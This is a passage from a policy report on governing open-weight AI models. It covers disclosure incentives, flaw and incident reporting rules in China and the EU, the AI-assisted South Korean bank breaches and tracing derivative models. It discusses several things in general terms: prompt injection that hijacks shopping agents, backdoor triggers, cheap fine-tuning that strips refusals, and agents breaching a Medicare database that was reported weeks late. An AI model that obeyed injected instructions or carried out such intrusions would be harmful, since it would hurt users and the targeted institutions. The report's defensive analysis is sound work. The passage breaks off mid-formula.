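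### Protection from lawsuits

A safe harbor is a legal provision that protects companies from liability or penalties if they meet certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one that would encourage American companies to release more open-weight models.

The leading AI labs want to work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. They have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Under the proposal, companies that claim this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute says that American open releases are now one-off events, so people who build on them cannot plan ahead.

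This trade would produce more open models, but not necessarily more information about them. Officials would learn the evaluator's findings only if the terms required the evaluator to share them. The simplest improvement would be to add a condition that the company publish its test results and a summary of its data filtering with each scheduled release, and give more sensitive details to the evaluator. The evaluator would also need the power to delay a release, because a fixed schedule puts pressure on everyone to approve the model.

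A company might decline the deal because rivals could distill its released models. The institute says this fear is part of why the leading labs do not open even their older models. A university or small nonprofit would have little use for antitrust protection, since it has few competitors to collude with. Because the deal would be optional, companies that want to keep all their models closed could give up the protection.

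A legislature could instead protect developers from lawsuits over misuse of their models if they had documented the models properly before release. This would be worth most to developers that expect such lawsuits. For example, if a hypothetical company sees a 1% chance of a $200 million judgment, full protection is worth about $2 million to it. It should document its model if describing its tests and data filtering costs $300,000.

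Now suppose the company must also publish a list of its training sources. If the list adds even a 0.5% chance of a copyright settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion, the expected cost rises by $7.5 million, and the company should refuse. The company might therefore disclose the safety information only if the deal leaves out copyright questions.

A university group that put the chance of the same judgment at one in 10,000 would value protection at only $20,000. It might refuse even the cheaper deal, so officials should not rely on a safe harbor to persuade small developers to disclose.

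Protecting developers from liability might also leave victims with nobody to sue. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. A broad safe harbor would settle the question in developers' favor before courts had considered many cases. A safer rule would cover only harms that the developer had honestly tested for and reported, and would withdraw the protection if the documentation turned out to be false.

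### Government purchasing

The federal government buys a lot of software, so it can set conditions on its purchases without regulating anyone else. For example, a July 2025 order required agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. An agency could similarly require test results and a description of data filtering.

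Open models complicate this, because an agency can download one for free without signing a contract with its developer. But many agencies would pay a cloud company or another contractor to run the model. The agency could require the contractor to supply the documentation with any model it offers. Contractors would then have a reason to choose the better-documented of two similar models.

Developers that sell related products or services would respond most to the condition. Amazon earns money from hosting, and Nvidia from chips, so federal customers matter to them even if the model is free. A foreign developer with no American government business could ignore the condition, and its models would still be available to everyone else.

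Making contractors liable would put more pressure on developers. According to Axios, the administration considered in 2025 letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would have been a mandate for the hosts, but a host facing that risk would have wanted to know how the developer had trained and tested the model, and might have refused to offer it without good answers.

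The 2025 order also shows a weakness of purchasing conditions. Each administration can use them for its own aims, and "ideological neutrality" is harder to test than resistance to tampering. A developer might turn down a contract because of a political condition, and officials would then lose the safety information too. Agencies should keep requests for safety documentation separate from political conditions and ask for items the developer can measure.

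### Public money for fully open models

A government can learn much more from a model it has funded, because a grant can require the developer to publish the training data and pipeline, record failed experiments and report any tests that went badly. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2, the nonprofit that makes OLMo, to build fully open models for scientific research.

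Spending more has political support. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists support for open-source AI among the Trump administration's policies. Hedlin wants safer American open-weight models to become a national priority, so that the US does not cede the field to China. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Model Panic* that policymakers' fear of open-source AI is giving ground to China. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

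If the government paid to promote a model because it is American, officials would still not know how its developer made it, so the funding should come with disclosure terms. These terms should not require the developer to publish dangerous documents that it filtered out of the training data.

A developer might decline a grant because publishing the data would help its competitors or invite copyright claims, and companies with billions of dollars to spend don't much need the money. Public funding will therefore mostly produce models for research, and it will not reveal how Moonshot filtered the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it could still help officials judge such models. A government could pay for several models that differ only in how their developers filtered the data, compare them, and use the results to decide which questions to ask companies.

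### Standards that developers write themselves

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the most detailed industry framework so far for open-weight models. Under it, a developer judges a release too dangerous if the settings where people will use the model, the people who might misuse it, and its capabilities together create more risk than society could withstand. Because an open-weight developer cannot exclude any user, it should set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities than a closed developer would.

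The reasoning is good, but Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a formula for combining the four, so two developers could use the framework carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Concordia AI and Z.ai also write that a capability may be acceptable in a resilient society but not in a less resilient one. But weights published for one country are available in every country. The developer therefore has to decide whose resilience to consider if, for example, a bank in Beijing can withstand attacks that use the model and a clinic in Malawi cannot.

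The framework would have developers provide documentation even for the least risky models. For models that reason at length before answering, developers should disclose whether safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risks remain. Before training starts, they should also estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Officials should ask for that estimate because it would exist months before the weights.

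A developer that adopts the framework can reassure customers and perhaps influence later laws. But Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote recommendations without penalties, so a developer can follow only the parts it likes, and a government learns only what each developer chooses to publish. The two organizations also say little about which details in the documentation might help attackers.

American companies have organized too. Goryachev reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed an alliance on AI security in late July. Joining does not necessarily commit a company to documenting its models, so officials should check what the members have promised.

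Chinese developers also have national guidance in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Concordia AI and Z.ai drew on the framework, and by their account TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about a downloaded model's risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Their text refers to version 2.0, but their source list has version 3.0, dated September 14, 2026.

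This would mostly help downstream users. A hospital that knew its responsibilities could add its own filters, but a foreign official would still not know what tests the developer had run. The guidance may still be the best starting point for talks with Chinese developers, because they are more likely to follow advice from a Chinese state committee than a voluntary American framework that does not cover their models.

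### Would developers stop releasing weights?

Developers and their allies warn that obligations could drive open models abroad or end their release. China is a useful test because its government has considered limiting releases.

In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected a three-level system. Companies could freely release models with basic capabilities, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

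On October 16, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover foreign deployment of models containing restricted technology, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. Already public technology would be exempt. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. The public comment period closed on November 15. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

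These proposals show that a government could greatly reduce releases. But they are export controls, and the ministry's stated reasons include misuse and national security, so they are not evidence that a company would stop releasing weights because it had to publish test results.

Chinese companies also have strong reasons to keep releasing open weights. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing supports open weights partly to make up for a shortage of computing power and to give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Webster points out that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but allowed their release. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, weeks after the draft controls appeared and three months after the EU could start enforcing its own disclosure rules. One release proves little about the final Chinese rules, but it suggests that the prospect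 of paperwork had not deterred Moonshot.

The worry that disclosure will discourage releases is more plausible for small developers. Nobody can count the models that these developers decided not to release, so the lack of visible cases is weak evidence against the worry. Officials could ask developers who withhold weights to explain why. They could also start with a short disclosure form and expand it only if developers keep releasing models.

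Chinese export licensing could reduce transparency much more than disclosure duties would. The October draft exempts access through websites, apps and online interfaces, so Chinese companies could keep selling their models abroad without publishing the weights. Foreign governments would then have to test those models through the companies' services, under the same limits that UK AISI and CAISI faced when they tested Kimi K3 before its release.

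## Reporting flaws and incidents in models that cannot be recalled

However carefully a developer tests a model before release, other people will find problems afterwards. A flaw report describes a weakness that could cause harm, such as a backdoor, while an incident report describes harm that has already happened, such as a break-in at a bank. Software companies have long handled flaws through coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, but this works much less well when nobody can fix the flaw.

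### How coordinated disclosure works for software

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a flaw in Log4j, a free logging program that runs inside a vast number of other products. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Alibaba privately told the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Log4j. The usual procedure for such a flaw is:

1. The finder reports it privately to the maintainer, with enough detail to reproduce it.
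2. The maintainer confirms it and works out how serious it is and which versions have it.
3. They agree how long to keep it secret. A common limit is 90 days, after which the finder may publish even if there is no fix.
4. If many companies use the code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University warns them privately.
5. The maintainer writes and tests a patch.
6. The maintainer releases the patch with a public notice and an identifying number, called a CVE, so that users can check whether they have the flaw.
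7. Users install the patch, and the finder may publish the technical details.

The secrecy gives the maintainer a head start on attackers, and the deadline discourages delay. Once the flaw is public, users have to act quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, the security company CrowdStrike studied attacks on publicly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 and found that 88% of the break-ins came within 48 hours of the flaw becoming public. That figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it does not mean that most published flaws lead to break-ins within two days. But a company that needs a week to protect itself should hear about a serious flaw before the public does.

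### Where the procedure breaks down

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

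The seven steps still work for flaws in an open release's ordinary code, such as the program that runs the model, but not for flaws in the weights.

The developer may have no reliable repair to offer at step 5, and no way to deliver one to existing copies at step 6. Step 4 is also difficult because the coordinator has to know whom to warn, and many companies may have built on the model, renamed it and passed it on. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many organizations in several countries, which also makes it hard to decide who is accountable. If the coordinator warns only the ten largest hosting companies, smaller ones will find out at the same time as attackers, but a warning to a thousand companies will probably reach some attackers too.

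Step 3 is also a problem because, without a fix, there is no obvious time to end the secrecy. Other people can study the same weights and find the same flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker finds it. The chance that an attacker has found it is then 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 71% after two years. Defenders who were never warned would be no better prepared after two years than on the first day. How long the flaw is kept secret should therefore depend on how soon companies can limit the harm.

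### Who should receive a report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. People who find flaws in AI systems would report them on a standard form. Developers would run reporting programs that accept many kinds of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits. A new system would pass reports to everyone a flaw might affect. The third proposal matters most for open models, because the original developer is only one of many parties who need the warning.

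An exercise with OLMo, Ai2's fully open model, suggests that developers can usefully respond to flaw reports by correcting a model's documentation. In August 2024, 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, as Sean McGregor and colleagues describe in *To Err Is AI*. A panel from OLMo's safety program paid those who showed that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards, and decided how to change the documentation. These corrections do not change copies already downloaded, but they can stop a hospital, for example, from using the model for something it does badly.

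Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose an AI Safety Hazard ID (ASH ID), an equivalent for safety hazards of the CVE identifiers used for security flaws. A company that had built on an open model could look up the original model's hazards by number. They intend the IDs mainly for announcing fixed flaws. IDs for open models would also need to cover unfixed flaws, with a note on what users can do in the meantime.

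Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm that has already happened, like the adverse event reporting systems for medicines. They point out that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers. For example, a health regulator could deal with a hospital chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The reports would also show where no regulator has the authority to act.

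The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing warnings about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party also recommended more sharing of threat information. Such a center could warn a power company quickly but would be less useful to a small app developer outside its membership.

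The developer can correct the documentation and train the next model differently, hosting companies can add filters, and regulators can warn the public, but none of them can do everything. A single coordinator should therefore receive reports and pass each one to whoever can act on it. The coordinator would need up-to-date contact details for hosting companies and large users. OpenAI's response to a breach shows why. After its agents broke into an Australian Medicare database, it told the government several weeks later, through a generic public email address, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. OpenAI has since required quick notice to organizations that its agents breach. OpenAI could trace this incident to its own agents, but the developer of a downloaded model might never learn of a similar attack.

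### China's 48-hour rule

A government might exploit the flaws reported to it. The best-documented example of this risk is a rule that China published in July 2021 and put into effect that September.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report software flaws in products they make or use to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw.

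Coordinated disclosure also discourages early publication, but the Chinese rules are unusual in that the state learns of flaws before anyone has fixed them. The ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. Organizations with access to CNCERT/CC's database include an office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service) and a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, and then telling the CIA and NSA to partner with CISA on the database.

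The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months in December 2021, apparently because the company had not reported the Log4j flaw to it directly and promptly. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) cautions that the legal basis was unclear. The ministry may have relied on the new rule or on a contract clause. Either way, other Chinese companies could see that telling only the maintainer about a flaw might get them punished.

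It is harder to show that the rule led to more attacks. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers were using more zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Microsoft judged that the increase "likely reflects" the rule's first full year, according to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*. Cary and Del Rosso reply that less than a year of data is not enough to show a trend.

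*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, concluded that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. But the ministry also has its own database, to which 151 partner companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. So its hackers could have learned of many flaws without the 48-hour rule.

The later figures do not rise steadily. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the security company Recorded Future, counts 12 zero-days used by Chinese hackers in 2023, five in 2024, and ten of the 104 found worldwide in part of 2025. The company suspects that China is saving flaws for a crisis, partly because researchers linked to China's state databases now disclose fewer flaws publicly, but it acknowledges that outsiders see only some attacks. A growing secret stockpile and a real decline in the use of zero-days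 could each produce these numbers.

There is good evidence that the rule gives intelligence agencies access to unfixed flaws, but weak evidence on how much they have used them. Defenders seem to have lost some information. CNCERT/CC disclosed fewer flaws in its public database after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost completely stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think it was probably waiting for patches.

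### The EU's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

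Dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an October 2023 open letter. They warned that governments might use the reports for spying, that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers, and that researchers might report fewer flaws to companies. They wanted companies to report a flaw only after a fix was available. They also wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks, and an exemption for good-faith research.

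Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but added safeguards. The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's harmless test does not trigger it. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay sharing a report, for instance while coordinated disclosure is under way. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. These safeguards limit who sees a report more than what a government may do with it. The most useful safeguard is probably that the first warning needs very little technical detail.

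The Act also sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, organizations that provide long-term support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators. They have to report exploited flaws only to the extent that they help develop the software, and they do not face fines.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
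| **What a company must report** | Any security flaw it discovers | Flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| **First deadline** | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| **First recipient** | Industry ministry | National emergency team and ENISA |
| **Who may see it next** | Police, CNCERT/CC and its partners, including state security | Emergency teams in other member states |
| **Clearly covers weights alone?** | No | No |

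The EU deadline is shorter, but the Chinese rule gives a government more new ways to attack. Under the EU rule, at least one attacker already knows about each flaw when officials receive the report. A rule for open models should also make exploitation the trigger for urgent reports, and let finders withhold details of unexploited flaws from government until officials need them to protect someone.

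### Do these rules cover AI models?

Both laws cover ordinary software that runs a model, but neither makes clear whether a file of weights counts as a product. The Atlantic Council notes that China's rule applies to providers of "network products". That clearly covers a bug in the program that runs Kimi K3, but it may not cover a prompt that gets around Kimi's refusals.

The EU Act covers apps and devices that contain AI. Suppose a company sells a shopping agent in Europe that uses an open model, and criminals take control of it with instructions hidden in web pages. The company would probably have to report this within 24 hours of finding out, even if the weakness came from the model. But the reporting duty does not cover people who remove the refusals from a copy on their own computer, because they are acting with the owner's permission. This is one of the most common ways of misusing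 open weights. The 14 days allowed for the final report might also never start if a flaw has no remedy.

The Chinese rule may affect AI more through the flaws that models find in other software. If the rule applied to all the flaws in the public ledger that Z.ai launched with GLM-5.3, the company would have had to report each one to the ministry within two days, before most of the affected projects could have fixed theirs. As models find more flaws, a duty like this gives a government many more ways to break into software.

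Because of the rule, anyone who reports a flaw to a Chinese developer should also assume that the Chinese state could have the details two days later. According to Recorded Future, the rule also prohibits disclosing flaws to foreign entities, although its text allows disclosure to the product's own maker. A researcher in Beijing who finds an undisclosed flaw in GLM-5.3 might therefore be able to tell Z.ai but not an American company that hosts the model.

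### What reports could tell an overseer about the South Korean breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other lenders. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, counted at least five affected lenders, and Smalley counted at least seven financial institutions. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) counted at least nine banks reported as targets. The counts may differ partly because some include banks that were targeted but didn't lose data. CrowdStrike considered the total unconfirmed.

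Shinhan Bank reported that the attacker had exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000. The numbers were 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. These four banks account for most of the 68,000 people in Smalley's total.

CrowdStrike published its findings on October 7. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker found and exploited weaknesses mainly with ARTEX, an open-source Chinese security-testing tool. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. This attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model.

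The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in some sessions. Many headlines mentioned Claude, but Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that it was unclear which model powered the other sessions. An official who compiled statistics from headlines could easily blame Claude for another model's work.

A bank's first incident report could have described how the attacker got in, whose data leaked and which internet addresses the attack came from. At one bank, the attacker entered through a service that brokers used to check on loans. Such details were enough for the first response, which did not require knowing which model was involved. Regulators told financial companies to check every system that outsiders could reach, and on October 6 they warned customers about scams that might use the stolen data.

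The banks probably could not have named the model anyway, because they saw only the traffic it produced. Police had identified 28 internet addresses by October 8 but found that most served to hide the attacker's tracks. CrowdStrike identified the models because the attacker had left folders of settings and session records open on the internet. A more careful attacker might have left no sign that DeepSeek was involved. Official counts of incidents involving open models will therefore tend to be too low.

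Even with the attacker's files, investigators could not answer some of the most important questions for regulating open models. According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. The reseller could have run its own copy of the weights or passed the requests on to DeepSeek. DeepSeek could have noticed the attack only if the reseller passed the requests on.

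The public reports also do not establish whether the attacker had to get around the model's safeguards, or how much harder the attack would have been with another model. ARTEX works with closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude as well. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models called South Korea "an early warning." The case is good evidence that criminals can use a capable open-weight model in real break-ins, but much weaker evidence that they needed one.

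DeepSeek apparently did what the attacker asked, so a faster report of a flaw in the model would not have prevented the breaches. The weaknesses that needed fixing were in the banks' systems. After the attacks, the developer of ARTEX stopped updating it and closed its source code, but modified English and Korean versions remained available.

A better incident form would have fields for the model and version, how the attacker got access to it, whether anyone had tampered with it, and the evidence for each answer. It should allow "unknown" as an answer, or people will guess. It should also include a request for the hosting company or reseller, if investigators identify one, to preserve its records.

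### What to do about a newly found flaw

An official or coordinator who learns of a flaw can go through these steps in order:

1. **Check whether anyone is exploiting it.** If so, warn those who can limit the harm on the same day, even if the analysis is incomplete, and meet any legal deadline, such as the EU's 24 hours.
2. **Find out where it is.** If it is in ordinary code, use the normal software procedure. If a model has found a flaw in someone else's program, tell that program's maintainer.
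3. **List who can do something about it.** For each recipient, write down what they could do and how long it would take. Leave out anyone who would only be interested to know.
4. **Write two versions.** The warning describes the effect, the affected models and what users can do. The technical report contains the trigger, prompts or method, and goes only to people who need it to reproduce or block the attack.
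5. **Consider where each report might go next.** If the developer might have to pass it to a government, first tell the hosting companies and software makers who can protect people, where the law allows.
6. **Set a date for the public warning.** Allow the main defenders enough time to prepare, up to 90 days. Publish sooner if attacks begin or the details leak.
7. **Keep the warning up to date.** Give the flaw a number, add affected derivatives as people identify them, and review every six months whether to keep the remaining details secret.

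Four invented cases show how the answers can differ:

| Flaw | Whom to tell first | Detail they need | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model's download files | The hosting site and developer, within a day | Full report | As soon as the site removes the files |
| Hidden instructions that take over shopping agents | Companies that run the agents, within two days | Working examples | General description after they add protection, or after 90 days |
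| A backdoor in a popular model | Large hosting companies, the developer and a government laboratory, within two days | The trigger, for those who can block it | Existence of the backdoor within a week; no trigger |
| A cheap way to restore filtered weapons knowledge | A government laboratory, within a week | Results first; the method in person if needed | None for now |

The public should be warned about the backdoor early because some of the people at risk will be using copies that nobody can trace. Once warned, they can stop using the model for important work, even if they never learn the trigger.

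In the last case, public silence is the better choice. Ordinary users could not protect themselves with the information, and skilled attackers would learn from even a short notice that a cheap method exists and is worth looking for. The laboratory could still use the results to advise developers who are about to release similar models. A finder who does not trust any available recipient to keep the method secret may reasonably tell nobody for a while, but should check regularly for signs that others have discovered it.

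## Tracing copies, modified versions and users after release

A coordinator who wants to warn the users of a flawed open model has to find them first. People copy the weights, change them, rename them and build them into products. A government that oversees only the original developer will learn about the model as it was first released, but little about its later versions and uses.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer's safety tests cover one particular model, and that no mechanism exists for testing its derivatives (the models people make by modifying it) before anyone uses them. Derivatives can behave very differently from the original. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays an estimate that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between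 3% and 6%.

### What two House committees found

That estimate appears in the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees spent seven months examining how three American companies use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had tried, or at least downloaded, models made by six or more Chinese companies. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It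 could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is part of a larger system could take six months.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. The committees call use hard to track mainly because a company can rely heavily on a model without leaving any trace in trade or spending figures. The committees put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading open-model site at 41% over the previous year, but download counts don't show who runs a model or for what.

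Anysphere's customers, by contrast, could not see that they were using a Chinese model. The company built Composer 2, its flagship model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and sold it under its own name. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* recounts that an independent developer found the connection within hours in the data Cursor sent back to users. An Anysphere co-founder said that not disclosing the base model had been a mistake, and Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership". So even a commercial relationship with the original developer did not make the model's origin public.

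The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny, which read about 20 of the 50 pages, found no allegation that any of them had broken the law. All three supplied documents and briefed staff, and the inquiry still took seven months. An inquiry like this can show that a problem exists, but it is too slow to keep track of thousands of companies.

One of the five groups of recommendations in the committees' report is headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the 12 recommendations. The most useful of these for tracing are a standard for documenting where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in an AI product. The committees also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and limits on their use in federal work and critical infrastructure.

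The committees investigated only Chinese models, but an unlabeled copy of Meta's Llama is just as hard to find. A tracing rule for Chinese models would also have to cover other models, because a buyer can rule out a Chinese model only by knowing which models a product contains.

### How use restrictions fade

Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on using them for surveillance or weapons. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked whether later versions still carry these conditions. They collected records of 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and its parent. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with use restrictions.

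Visible evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. The share of descendants that still show a restriction after h steps is therefore roughly

0.5^(h/1.31)

or 59% after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. Each new developer has to restate the conditions on the new model's page, and many do not.

Xu and colleagues also found that at the seventh step, the public record was good enough to tell whether any restriction applied to a model in only 9% of cases. They call this depth the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models beyond it can't be audited from public information. But the record was already inadequate for 62% of models after a single step, so officials should not assume that it is adequate for the first six steps.

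The early steps also matter more because most people use models close to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice.

Use restrictions are lost even more often when a model is built into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that applications kept licenses with use restrictions in 0.4% of cases. Some license records are misleading as well as incomplete. In 91,067 of the 232,270 supply chains studied in *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a product with a definite license relied on a component whose license was unknown. A company that checked only the product's license would think the terms were settled.

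The original model's documentation is often thin. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the pages of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had some documentation, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen, for example, but the models' pages don't mention it and their licenses allow almost any use. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

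None of this shows that people break the restrictions, which may still be legally binding when nobody can see them. The more worrying implication for officials is that warnings about flaws would probably disappear in much the same way, because they appear on the same pages as the license.

Strict license terms persist better in ordinary software than in AI models. Xu and colleagues followed strict licenses through Python packages. On a scale where the strictest license scores 1, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps and then roughly leveled off. Python packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, and component lists would bring the same practice to AI.

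### Component lists

A component list for a shopping agent might name the model and its version, the model it was adapted from, the main datasets, the filters around it and the company that supplied each part. When someone reports a flaw in a model, the agent's maker can search the list for that model instead of relying on its engineers' memory.

An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in 2026 would require such lists for AI systems that the Defense Department uses. The lists would have to be machine-readable and detailed enough for the department to judge quickly how a new vulnerability affects it. The department would receive a list within 48 hours of asking. Chae and colleagues also propose that developers disclose a model's "heritage", including any other models whose outputs they used in training. That would reveal distillation, which a list of files would not show.

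An accurate list reaches the last buyer of a modified model only if every company in the chain updates it and passes it on. If each of four companies does so correctly 90% of the time, this happens 66% of the time. The method also depends on honesty, and criminals won't write lists at all. Anysphere knew which model it had built Composer 2 on, but a list would have helped its customers only if the law had required the company to show it to them.

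DoorDash's answer to the committees shows that a large company can produce an inventory when asked. But its $5,000 cutoff would be a poor rule for safety. A small model that sorts messages from patients might cost less than that to run, and a hospital would still need to know if the model had a backdoor. It would be better to choose which models to list based on what they do.

### Records at hosting sites and cloud providers

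Hosting sites could require anyone who uploads a model to name the parent model it was derived from. Hugging Face has a field for this, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of the site's models document no parent, according to an earlier study cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

Xu and colleagues simulated several rules for hosting sites. One type of rule made a model with missing information automatically inherit its ancestors' restrictions. Because many of the affected models had no ancestor with usable information, this made no difference to the seven-step horizon unless the site enforced it for more than half of them. Requiring every uploader to declare a license worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 steps at 75%.

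Those results make the second rule look somewhat better than it is. The simulation counted a model as restricted by default if neither it nor any of its ancestors had usable license information. Xu and colleagues were measuring whether models had a definite status, so this default improved the results even though the status could be wrong. A real site would do better to let uploaders answer "unknown" and show that answer to everyone downstream.

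A hosting site can track uploads and downloads but not what happens afterwards. A cloud provider that offers Qwen as a ready-made service knows which customers use it, while one that rents out bare machines may not know what runs on them. Neither can see a model running on someone's own computer.

Intermediaries make even good records hard to interpret. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of collecting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. Most of those American models were closed, so their American developers received every request. But the requests came through cloud providers, resellers that automatically obscure data about the user, and gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations".

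The agencies recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, since no single company sees the whole campaign. The same cooperation would help investigators identify who ran an open model in an attack like the one on the South Korean banks. However, accounts of such activity can easily be wrong. The advisory dates DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

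### Reading a model's ancestry from its weights

Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified model still resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, modelDNA, takes samples from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they match. One of its measures is the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers x and y:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

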